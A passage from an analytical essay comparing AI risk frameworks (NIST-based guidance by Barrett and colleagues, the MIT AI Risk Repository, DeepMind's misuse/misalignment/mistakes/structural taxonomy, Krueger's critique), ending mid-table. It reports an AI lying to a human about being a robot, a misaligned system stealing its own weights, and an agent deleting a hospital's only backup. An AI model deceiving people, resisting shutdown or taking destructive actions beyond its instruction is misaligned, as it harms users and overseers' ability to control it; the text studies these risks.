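Barrett and colleagues take their reason for using one term from software security. They acknowledge in a footnote that some sources define the terms more narrowly, according to the person's intent. They follow the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes security advice for programmers and makes no such distinction, because one safeguard can often stop both accidental and deliberate misuse. Their example is input validation, in which a program accepts only inputs that meet specific criteria. Suppose the software for a hospital's infusion pumps accepts only rates of up to 20 millilitres an hour. This check stops both a nurse who types 200 by mistake and an attacker who types it on purpose.

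The argument is weaker for a chatbot. Declining every question about doses would protect the girl and hinder the poisoner, but he can pretend to be a nurse, split his question into harmless parts or go to another chatbot. A warning about liver damage might save her life but would only confirm to him that he had picked a suitable drug. The company also has to estimate the likelihood of each case differently. Its logs show how often pupils ask about their health, but an attacker changes his method when a safeguard stops him. A single term for both is therefore more useful for finding dangers than for choosing safeguards. Barrett and colleagues let a team treat accidents and malicious misuse separately as long as it consistently considers both.

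A more basic weakness is that the definition explains "misuse case" with the verb "misuse" and never states what makes a use a misuse. The instructions help a little by having a company list other potentially beneficial uses as well as misuse cases, so a use outside the intended purpose isn't automatically misuse. A retired man who practises his French on the homework chatbot, for example, has found another good use for it. The girl's question could go on either list, because a correct answer would have helped her. The company should consider assessing it in both cases. Barrett and colleagues point out that a sensitive use can raise the risk of a system whose intended use looks harmless.

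For each misuse case, the company also considers whether someone is attacking the AI system or using it to attack someone else. NIST staff made much the same distinction in 2026, between attacks on AI and harm caused by AI. Accidental misuse fits neither description. The girl, for example, attacked nobody, so a company that built its form around this question would have no category for her case.

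The search for misuse cases should run from a system's planning to its retirement, with a review at least once a year, and involve security staff as well as people who work on the product, policy and ethics. As a precedent, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, an early language model, listed several categories of possible misuse. According to Barrett and colleagues, the list apparently influenced which uses OpenAI later prohibited for its successor, GPT-3.

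### Foreseeable impacts and who bears them

In the next step, the company looks for "reasonably foreseeable potential impacts", whether or not anyone misused the system. Barrett and colleagues arrange the harmful ones by who or what bears them:

- the organisation's own operations, including its reputation and staff morale, and its assets, including the legal costs of problems it creates for individuals;
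- other organisations;
- individuals, through their health, safety, well-being or fundamental rights;
- groups, including those that are likely to suffer disproportionately;
- the nation or society, through damage to critical infrastructure, economic or national security, democratic institutions, quality of life or the environment.

The AI failure that stops a country's payments for a week clearly belongs in the last category, even if nobody is injured. The list also covers the harm to pupils who learn less because they use the homework chatbot as intended, under groups or quality of life. Much of the list comes from older NIST publications on security and privacy, so it should be familiar to a company's risk managers.

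Barrett and colleagues argue that those risk managers should assess harm to society because it can lead to lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability for their company. This is persuasive when a company's own chatbot gives two million pupils the wrong dose. It is less persuasive when nobody can trace the damage, for instance when thirty different chatbots each make pupils slightly worse at writing. Also, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one would not add to the company's losses.

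### Can a "Black Swan" be foreseeable?

Barrett and colleagues warn assessors against considering only the most likely scenarios. They say assessors should also consider "novel or extreme 'Black Swan' events" and scenarios whose probability or consequences cannot yet be measured. Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term "Black Swan" for a rare event with an extreme impact that lies outside normal expectations and seems predictable only in hindsight. Barrett and colleagues write that the reasonably foreseeable risks to society could include Black Swans, but they define neither "reasonably foreseeable" nor "Black Swan", and it is hard to see how a careful assessor should have foreseen an event that nobody expects.

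On the best reading the text allows, an impact can be foreseeable even when the event that causes it is not. Suppose a developer's model runs in hospitals, banks and power companies. The developer can predict that a fault in the shared model might affect all three sectors on the same day, leaving people without treatment, cash or electricity, even though it cannot predict which unusual input will make the model fail, or when. This reading fits the instructions, which apply "reasonably foreseeable" to impacts and tell assessors to look for general warning signs such as correlated failures. It also matches Justice Goldenhersh's point in the forage wagon case that a danger is easier to foresee when it is described in less detail.

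Barrett and colleagues probably also use "Black Swan" more loosely than Taleb does. A novel scenario has never happened, but people can still imagine it, and the *Wagon Mound* test covers remote risks too.

The guidance offers ways to limit surprise from events that nobody has anticipated. Assessors ask whether their answers would change if they looked beyond the next year. They also choose in advance which developments would trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard that stops working or much more powerful AI systems arriving earlier than expected. Developers have to notice these developments and reassess, but they don't have to predict all the consequences.

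The courts kept far-fetched risks out of the foreseeability test, but Barrett and colleagues set no such limit, so an assessor who takes the instruction about extreme scenarios literally has no obvious place to stop. In practice, the budget will determine how far the assessment goes. Barrett and colleagues accept that some organisations will first sort their systems and study the ones that seem low-risk less thoroughly. The assessment also still omits any danger that nobody has imagined in any form. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would at least give such dangers an entry and a probability.

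Here too, companies may worry that recording a hazard could help someone sue them, but leaving out an extreme scenario also carries risk. Barrett and colleagues expect that courts and insurers may want companies to show they followed NIST's framework as part of taking due care, and a risk assessment with an obvious gap would be poor evidence of that.

### A five-level scale from information security

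Barrett and colleagues rate the size of an impact using a scale from SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment. NIST wrote the guide for information security, so the scale describes the effects of a "threat event" such as a break-in to a computer network.

| Level | Adverse effect | On an organisation | On individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | As for "high", but more than one effect | As for "high", but more than one effect |
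| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform a primary function, or suffers major damage or financial loss | Death or serious life-threatening injury |
| Moderate | Serious | It works much less effectively, or suffers significant damage or loss | Significant harm that is not life-threatening |
| Low | Limited | It works noticeably less effectively, or suffers minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
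| Very low | Negligible | No example | No example |

Barrett and colleagues changed the wording of the levels in only one place. SP 800-30 lists the possible victims as the organisation, its assets, individuals, other organisations and "the Nation". Barrett and colleagues replace "the Nation" with "the Nation or society as a whole", a phrase they adapted from an early draft of NIST's AI framework. "Nation" makes sense for a US government agency concerned about foreign hackers. It fits less well if a chatbot misinforms pupils in six countries, or if public trust in news declines while the state works normally. The new wording adds society as a possible victim but does not change how severe the harm must be to reach a given level.

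The Berkeley guidance also recommends that NIST replace "serious" and "significant" in the middle of the scale, because they sound close to "severe", so that "moderate" would sit more evenly between "low" and "high". It keeps the old words in its own version to stay consistent with SP 800-30.

### Factors that could lead to catastrophe

The larger change is a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society, which Barrett and colleagues add under "high". It starts with correlated failures across critical infrastructure and essential services. Suppose that ten hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, and that each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

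(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

which is effectively never. If all ten hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. But when one hospital's system fails, ambulances can go to the other nine, and when all ten fail they have nowhere to go.

The list then covers other effects that build up at the scale of a society. Barrett and colleagues take their account of these from Richard Mallah and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Small harms can accumulate into a large one, as when pupils learn slightly less every year. A disaster that is improbable in the short term can become fairly likely over a longer period. For example, if its probability is 2% a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is

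1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or nearly one in five. An assessor who looked only at the coming year would miss most of that risk. Some harms stay hidden until people find new uses for a system or it meets unfamiliar conditions, and others appear only in combination with another problem.

Barrett and colleagues' example of such a build-up is correlated bias. If one warehouse's hiring software wrongly marks down older applicants, they can apply elsewhere, but if most warehouses use the same software, those applicants may not find work in the industry.

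Another factor is the potential for many high-impact uses or misuses beyond a system's original purpose, including improving AI systems. The last factor is mis-specified goals, where developers use a simple measure in place of what they want. Barrett and colleagues mention social media recommendation software that learned to show people extremist content because it kept them engaged.

These factors help an assessor identify where a disaster might come from, but they don't set a minimum size for one. They also don't distinguish the most capable models from one another. A cutting-edge language model has the potential for many high-impact uses almost by definition, so every company that builds one will mark that factor as present.

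### One death and the word "catastrophic"

The scale has no example of a catastrophic effect on society. All four examples of a "severe or catastrophic" effect in SP 800-30 concern an organisation or individuals, and Barrett and colleagues kept them unchanged. The examples include a company that can no longer perform one of its main functions and a person who dies or suffers a serious life-threatening injury. If the girl's liver damage threatened her life, its literal rating is "high". The scale does not distinguish "severe" from "catastrophic" effects.

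"Very high" doesn't solve the problem, because it requires only more than one severe effect. If the girl's family sues and the homework company suffers a major financial loss, the incident has had two severe effects, one on her and one on the company. It could then receive the highest rating, the same as a pandemic someone started with AI's help. The case of the two million pupils with the wrong dose would also receive that rating, which wouldn't show that it is far worse than hers.

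The low bar makes sense for Barrett and colleagues' purpose. They wanted guidance that would fit into companies' existing risk procedures, and a scale NIST had published was an easy choice. Including a single death does little harm when a rating only decides which scenarios deserve a closer look. The bar matters much more if a rule on when to stop development depends on the word "catastrophic".

Barrett and colleagues also say a company may use a similar scale, or make numerical estimates and set its own limits between categories. For general-purpose models, they suggest estimating deaths or quality-adjusted life years, a measure in which one year of full health counts as one. Such estimates can show that one scenario is thousands of times worse than another with the same rating. They do not give a number at which a harm becomes catastrophic.

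### The terms in the 2025 Profile

The same group later adapted its guidance for developers of general-purpose models. NIST calls such an adaptation of its framework a profile. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tell developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" as well as reasonably foreseeable impacts. The 2022 guidance did not limit the search for misuse cases to reasonably foreseeable ones, and it used "misuse" and "abuse" to mean the same thing. The new phrase lists both terms, which leaves it unclear whether they now differ.

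The Profile addresses models without a single purpose more directly than the EU's definition of misuse does. Developers should look for foreseeable uses beyond the model's original purpose, or for any foreseeable use if it has no specific purpose. They should also consider what other companies are likely to connect to the model, such as tools that let it act on other systems. A developer could not then dismiss a harmful bank transfer made through such a tool just because the model produced only text when it was released.

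The glossary does not define misuse or reasonably foreseeable impact. Barrett and colleagues write that they intend their use of such terms to be "broadly consistent" with sources such as the 2022 paper, a NIST glossary and ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on AI impact assessment, which was still unpublished in January 2025. The 2022 paper, NIST and ISO are close on impact, since all three include effects on society as well as on the user and the company. They differ on misuse, which covers both accidents and malice in the 2022 paper, only deliberate acts in NIST's AI 800-1, and only predictable behaviour in ISO's safety standards.

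The 2025 Profile adds to the list of dangerous factors damage to public trust and democratic processes, disruption of the labour market, the ability to cause physical harm directly, and the ability to manipulate or deceive people. Developers should generally expect a greater impact when more factors are present, particularly if they might interact. The team may turn the list into a scoring system in a future version.

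The heading above the factors also broadened, from factors that could lead to "severe or catastrophic consequences for society" in 2022 to those that can lead to "significant, severe, or catastrophic harms" to individuals, groups, organisations and society in 2025. SP 800-30 uses "significant" to describe the moderate level, so a non-life-threatening injury could now qualify.

This affects the advice on when to stop. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues suggested limits to prevent a substantial probability of catastrophic outcomes that a developer had not adequately mitigated. The 2025 Profile extends this advice to significant and severe outcomes. Taken literally, that would rule out a model with a substantial chance of giving one person a broken arm, unless the developer had adequately mitigated the risk. The team surely didn't intend this, and a developer can avoid it by setting sensible limits.

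NIST's wording shifted in a similar direction, as two passages quoted by Barrett and colleagues show. The 2023 framework gives "catastrophic risks are present" as a reason to stop, while the 2024 Generative AI Profile has "large-scale risks could occur". "Large-scale" at least refers to size, so it describes a societal event better than "catastrophic" as SP 800-30 uses it. But "could occur" is a broad condition, because large-scale risks could occur with almost any popular chatbot.

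Loose wording matters little in voluntary guidance, but the Berkeley team wants standards of this kind to be mandatory. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, it argued that developers of general-purpose models should have to follow them and that regulators should have the power to enforce them. Regulators would then have to decide what the wording covers, including whether a broken arm counts.

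### When the harmful actor is the system

The 2022 definition of a misuse case requires an adversary or an intended user to misuse the system. By 2025 the Berkeley team was also concerned about harmful behaviour that no user had asked for. One example from Barrett and colleagues is a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had given it the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and had told it to use a human worker, but had not specifically told it to lie.

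The 2025 Profile lists AI agents among the factors that could lead to catastrophe, but it contains little advice on managing them because the team thought "we do not yet know enough about this technology in practice".

Version 1.1 was the first annual update of the Profile, according to *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, an announcement from CITRIS, the University of California institute whose policy lab took part in the work. No later version seems to have followed, but in February 2026 Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a separate 67-page Agentic AI Profile by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports their view that a model-centred approach cannot adequately deal with systems that make independent decisions and pursue sub-goals. The launch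 notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, makes the more modest claim that agents share many risks with other advanced AI and add new ones because they operate independently.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the Berkeley profile as one of several frameworks that emphasise how an outcome comes about instead of judging the outcome in isolation. The main change is that an assessor follows how an agent makes and revises its plans, picks its tools and alters its environment over many steps.

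When someone told the hospital agent to free up storage space, it deleted the only backup of the patient records. In a test, it might have deleted old video files first, found enough space and stopped. An assessor who looked only at the result would pass it, but one who read its steps might see that the backup was next on its list and that nothing would have prevented the deletion.

Examining the steps makes the danger easier to foresee, but the incident still isn't misuse under the 2022 definition, because the agent is neither an adversary nor an intended user and the employee gave it an ordinary instruction. The hospital could call it accidental misuse if it blamed the employee for giving the agent too much access. Otherwise it would have to record the loss as a foreseeable impact, with a mis-specified goal as the likely cause, since the employee asked for free space without saying which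 files had to be kept.

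## Academic taxonomies of misuse and intent

Barrett and colleagues put accidents and attacks under one term because one safeguard can often stop both. Most academic researchers separate them, sorting AI risks by who or what causes the harm and whether anyone intended it. The girl who followed the homework chatbot's advice and the poisoner who asks it for a lethal dose therefore fall into different categories. Nobody has to comply with these taxonomies, but Google DeepMind has organised its safety strategy around one of them.

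### Malicious use, accidents and structure

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), written after a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, surveys the ways people could use AI to threaten security. It defines malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". This includes attacks on AI systems, such as making a self-driving car crash, as well as attacks that use AI. Brundage and colleagues also judge harm from the victim's point of view. For example, a secret police force may consider its surveillance of dissidents lawful and useful, but the dissidents would not.

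Brundage and colleagues describe algorithmic bias in passing as an unintentional form of AI misuse, so they used "misuse" more broadly than "malicious use". Their 2018 report leaves out mass unemployment and races in which competing groups neglect safety. They considered such threats real and urgent, but these can arise without malicious intent.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach in the field. In their account, misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and an accident happens when an AI system behaves in unintended ways. Faking a video of a politician would be misuse, while a self-driving car misreading the road would be an accident. They thought these two categories left out a lot, and proposed adding a "structural" perspective on how technology changes people's incentives.

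Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) then drew up a longer list for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes 21 risks in six areas. Only one area, malicious uses, depends on intent, and it covers product developers as well as users who try to cause harm. The other five depend on the kind of harm or how it comes about. The girl's overdose would go under misinformation harms, which include bad medical advice, but it could also go under human-computer interaction harms, which include people overestimating a chatbot because it seems human.

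Mixing the two principles makes some overlap unavoidable. The same false news story is a misinformation harm if the model invents it and a malicious use if a propagandist requests it.

### How the MIT repository sorts 1,725 risks

By the mid-2020s there were dozens of such lists, and a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to combine them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn that writers use the same name for different risks and also give a single risk several names. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

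The team searched a database of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 separate records. Software used the team's early screening decisions to predict which records were likely to be relevant, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. It read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31, and the team extracted 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 documents.

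The repository sorts risks in two ways. One is a causal taxonomy that records what entity caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it occurred. The team could apply this taxonomy to only 1,480 of the risks because the other descriptions were too vague or did not describe a risk.

| Causal factor | Shares of the 1,480 coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
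| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Domain 4, "Malicious actors & misuse", has three subdomains. The first covers disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale. The second covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and the third covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

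Each risk gets exactly one code per causal factor but may belong to several domains. The examples below show how the two schemes could apply to the same case.

| Example | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a model to write software that locks hospital files | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| A pupil hands in the homework chatbot's essay as his own | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
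| A girl follows the chatbot's wrong advice on painkillers | AI, or other | Unintentional | After deployment | False or misleading information; overreliance and unsafe use |
| An employee corrupts a model's training data | Human | Intentional | Before deployment | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| A model becomes able to find flaws in hospital software | Other | Other | Other | AI possessing dangerous capabilities |

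Domain 4 only partly matches malicious intent. It includes the pupil because Slattery and colleagues list plagiarism in education among the ways people use AI to gain an advantage over others. It leaves out the employee, who is plainly malicious but attacks an AI system instead of using one. The last example cannot yet be attributed to malice, because under its subdomain's description a dangerous capability may lead to mass harm through malicious people, a misaligned system or a simple failure.

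### What the 35% measures

About 518 of the 1,480 risks (35 per cent) are coded as intentional, but not all of them are malicious use. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and people can expect an outcome without wanting it. Suppose the homework company knows from its tests that the chatbot will give some pupils dangerous advice, and releases it anyway because the school year is about to start. An assessor who treats the chatbot's answer as the cause will probably code the overdose as AI and unintentional. One who treats the release as the cause could code it as human and intentional, although nobody at the company wanted to hurt anyone. The entity can also be an AI system pursuing its own goal, so some intentional risks involve no human intent.

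The shares describe what the 74 documents contain, not how often harm occurs or how severe it is, and a risk listed in ten documents can appear ten times. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which is undated, applies the repository's categories to reported incidents and classifies 51% of them as intentional. In the malicious actors and misuse domain, 329 of the 426 incidents (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Deliberate harm therefore makes up a larger share of reported incidents than of the risks researchers list. This may partly reflect what journalists choose to report, since a deepfake scam is more newsworthy than a slightly inaccurate medical chatbot.

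The figures have also changed as the repository has grown. An earlier version, reported by MIT's Sloan School of Management, attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, compared with 42% and 38% now. The share of intentional risks was 35% in both versions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would code new risks consistently, and that many risks come from people and AI systems together. Small differences between the shares probably mean little.

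### Four risk areas at Google DeepMind

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have in mind a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might get its help to attack a power grid.
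- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that its overseers will accept.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might burn out a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

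Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad technical sense. They treat harm as misalignment if its cause lies within the AI system or its training, so that someone could in principle predict it by examining the system. The cause counts even if the system cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity, to detect it. Harm is a mistake if it depends on outside facts the system never had. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral.

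The girl's overdose could therefore be either a mistake or misalignment. If she had already taken a cold remedy containing the same painkiller and didn't mention it, the chatbot's dose might have been right for most people, and its answer would be a mistake. But if its training had rewarded confident answers, and a probe would have shown that the model treated the figure as doubtful, it would be misalignment. The same broad meaning of misalignment covers a lending model that rejects applicants from minority groups because part of the model responds to their ethnicity, though few people would say that such a model knows it is doing wrong.

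The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. An investigator can classify the overdose as a malfunction without finding out what information the model had. The report uses "systemic risks" to mean broad effects of AI's spread through society, whereas the AI Act uses the term only for risks specific to the most capable models.

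### Harmful intent or the designer's purpose

AI ethics and AI safety research have developed largely separately, which affects what counts as misuse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and sorted them by the risks they address, using a set of categories they wrote for each field.

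One taxonomy's ethics category for malicious use, taken from Weidinger and colleagues, covers people who intentionally use an AI system to cause harm. Its nearest safety category, "Adversarial attacks", covers external misuse for "malicious or benign purposes other than what their designers have intended", so it does not require harmful intent.

Jailbreaking appears in both sets of categories. A thief who jailbreaks a model to write a scam meets both definitions. A pupil who jailbreaks the homework chatbot to make it swear meets only the safety research definition, because he uses it in a way its designer didn't intend but means no harm. Read literally, that definition also covers the girl's medical question, although few people would call her question an adversarial attack.

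This contrast comes from the wording of the categories, so it doesn't establish that most ethics papers define misuse one way and most safety papers another. The number of papers in each category does show a difference in emphasis. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who could give each paper up to three labels, used their six labels for malicious use in ethics a total of 33 times and their single label for bias in automated decisions 843 times. Deliberate abuse is a minor topic in the ethics literature, which may explain why its definition there has stayed simple.

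### A government that uses its own model

Sorting misuse by intent works well when an outsider abuses a company's product, but is harder when the people who control the model use it to do harm. For example, an interior ministry might train a model to read private messages and list citizens who are likely to join a protest, and the police might then arrest them before it takes place.

The ministry's use of its own model is not misuse under Google DeepMind's definition, because the ministry is both developer and user, so nobody has gone against the developer's intent. It isn't misalignment, because the model does what the ministry wants, or a mistake, because the ministry wants the arrests. Shah and colleagues include surveillance and entrenched dictatorships among their examples of structural risk, but they define structural harms as ones that no human or AI intends, and the ministry intends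 this one. They say that their four risk areas are not exhaustive.

The older definitions fit the case better. Weidinger and colleagues list illegitimate surveillance and censorship under malicious uses, and Brundage and colleagues would include the ministry's project because it is meant to undermine other people's security. Under the MIT repository's categories, it would be caused by humans, intentional and in the domain for malicious actors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the related danger of AI-assisted coups in the safety literature, but classified it as a domain-specific risk, separate from misuse by outsiders.

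The gap in the DeepMind definition makes sense because the paper is a developer's plan for protecting its models from other people. Its main tools are refusals, monitoring and limits on access, none of which would stop a developer that controls them all. The definition becomes a problem when used for other purposes, such as a law against misuse, where it would exempt anyone powerful enough to train their own model. It also leaves unclear whose intent counts within an organisation. A chief executive who secretly uses the company's model to blackmail a rival is misusing it if "the developer" means the company and its policies, but arguably not if it means the person in charge.

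### Recklessness without malice

Recklessness is even harder to classify. The student whose experiment with a self-copying program closed a hospital did not intend the harm, so Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse excludes his case. The harm would then count as either misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the model had the information to predict the damage. Both terms describe the AI system and leave out the student's recklessness with other people's computers.

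Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to this pair of terms ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). He expects most dangerous deployments to be reckless or negligent. He thinks "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, which lets developers off too lightly, and "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, which few people do. Criminal law draws finer distinctions, between aiming at a harm, knowing that it will follow, consciously taking an unreasonable risk of it, and failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

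Several researchers who replied to Krueger disagreed with him about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes said people are often blamed for accidents, such as a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, noted that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. They are right about ordinary English. Krueger's stronger point, which Byrnes accepted, is that accident and misuse should not be the only two categories. If two armies use AI systems against each other and the fighting kills everyone, it is hard to call the result an accident, but neither side has to have been a "bad actor" for this to happen.

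Rob Bensinger, another participant, suggested that if someone tries to become a dictator with an AI system but can't control it, the outcome should count as an accident, because their intent didn't affect what happened. This rule works for predicting outcomes but would be a poor one for a court, where the attempted coup would still matter. Recklessness is also hard to classify in the MIT repository. The hospital's closure was not quite an expected outcome of the student's experiment, but it was hardly unexpected if he had read about computer worms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of unethical use would cover him most easily, though people could still disagree about what counts as unethical.

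### An agent that causes harm nobody asked for

When an AI agent causes harm while following an ordinary instruction, human intent can't determine how to classify the harm. The hospital agent that deleted the only backup of the patient records was trying to free up storage space, as an employee had asked. Shah and colleagues would first ask what information the agent had. If it had read an "only copy" label on the file, the deletion is probably misalignment. If the hospital kept that information on paper, where the agent couldn't see it, the deletion was a mistake.

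The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agent deleted the file because it lacked information, the hospital could give it access to the backup register. If the agent already had the information it needed, more won't help much, and the developer has to change the training or limit what the agent can do without approval. Investigators can tell which explanation is right only if they have detailed logs and perhaps access to the model's internal activity, and a hospital that rents the agent from another company may have neither.

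Shah and colleagues expect some incidents to combine several areas of risk. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of its own weights, which would be misalignment by the system and misuse by the criminal. They recommend starting with the defences for both. The MIT repository allows only one entity for each risk, so an assessor would have to list the entity in this case as human, AI or "other".

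### Harm without a single culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that even when everyone agrees on what "accident" and "misuse" mean, the terms lead people to focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. People then propose solutions aimed at that step, such as punishing the criminal or training the engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

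One of their examples is a disputed theory about the First World War. Railway timetables required countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a huge war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. If it helped one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if neither wanted war. The war might not involve any AI systems.

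Their test for a structural cause is whether the danger would remain if one person or organisation behaved differently. Suppose five companies sell homework chatbots, and each cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to two to release new versions before the others. If one company goes back to eight weeks, schools that want the newest version buy from the other four. Pupils are almost as likely to get dangerous advice as before, and the careful company may go out of business. A rule that applied to all five would work better than asking any one of them to test for longer.

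Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency braking off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the project.

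This example supports part of the argument, because the pressure helps explain the engineers' decision and better cameras would not have saved the victim. But leaving the braking on would have, so the crash fails the test that one party's behaviour makes no difference. Incentives contributed to the crash, but it was also an accident, and probably a reckless one. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, similarly argues that structural risks can overlap with misuse and accidents, and that a separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

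It therefore seems better to look for structural causes in every case than to classify only some cases as "structural". A company that has classified an event as misuse can still ask which incentives made the misuse easier. If "structural" is only one of four categories, companies may treat the risks in it as someone else's responsibility. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their strategy because these risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide. That describes a developer's limits fairly, but it means that a risk no single company can fix may be left out of every company's plan.

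### Why defenders still care about intent

The best reply to the structural critique is that knowing which actor, if any, has bad intent changes what a defender should do. Shah and colleagues chose their areas on this basis. Someone who misuses a model on purpose will look for a way around each safeguard, so the developer restricts dangerous abilities to vetted users, watches for suspicious requests, protects the model's weights from theft and hires people to attack its defences. With a misaligned model, the developer has to treat the system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can do and monitoring what it does. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary testing, automatic checks on the system's actions and gradual release can prevent most of them.

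A commenter on Krueger's post made the same point about guns, which can kill people when someone mistakes a real one for a stage prop, in school shootings and in war. Safety rules on film sets would help with the first, security and legislation with the second, and diplomacy with the third. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, and that every written use of the distinction he could remember had been counterproductive. The DeepMind paper, published two years later, is a reasonable counterexample, since it connects each kind of intent to specific defences and also covers mistakes and structural risks as separate areas.

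Intent is less useful for finding dangers than the single term Barrett and colleagues use. A company could combine the two approaches by first listing an event, such as a dangerous dose, and then asking how an innocent user, a malicious user and the system itself might each cause it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that both misaligned AGI and the misuse of aligned AGI could be catastrophic, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is less likely to pursue its own goals, but it may also be more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend more robust models, control methods that limit what an AI system can do and, above all, good governance. A developer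 that tracks the two risks separately could reduce one without noticing that it had increased the other.

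## Academic definitions of societal-scale risk

Sorting risks by intent does not establish how large a harm must be before it concerns a whole society. Researchers who write about "societal-scale", "systemic" or "intolerable" risks start with the size of the harm, then divide the large risks by who built the system, what it damages or how the damage spreads. They define "large" differently, and few give a numerical threshold.

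### Six types of societal-scale harm

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, distinguish harm to individual people from harm to an entire society. They illustrate this by annotating the diagram of possible harms in NIST's 2022 draft of its risk framework. Their text counts two parts of the diagram as societal-scale, "societal harm" and harm to a system such as the financial system or global supply chains. NIST's final version keeps these in separate classes. Critch and Russell also include harm to individuals or groups when it is "sufficiently widespread", but they don't specify how widespread that is. Harm to the two million pupils who receive the wrong dose would probably qualify, but harm to the girl alone would not.

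They sort these harms by accountability, with a method based on fault tree analysis. Engineers who use it start from a failure they want to avoid and branch on one condition after another until every possible cause has a place. Critch and Russell start from a societal-scale harm that AI has brought about, and ask up to five questions:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology?
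2. Did its creators expect a major impact on society?
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society?
4. Did they intend to harm anyone?
5. Were they mainly acting for a state?

The first "no" settles the type, and five yeses lead to the sixth.

| Type | Who created the technology, and what they expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
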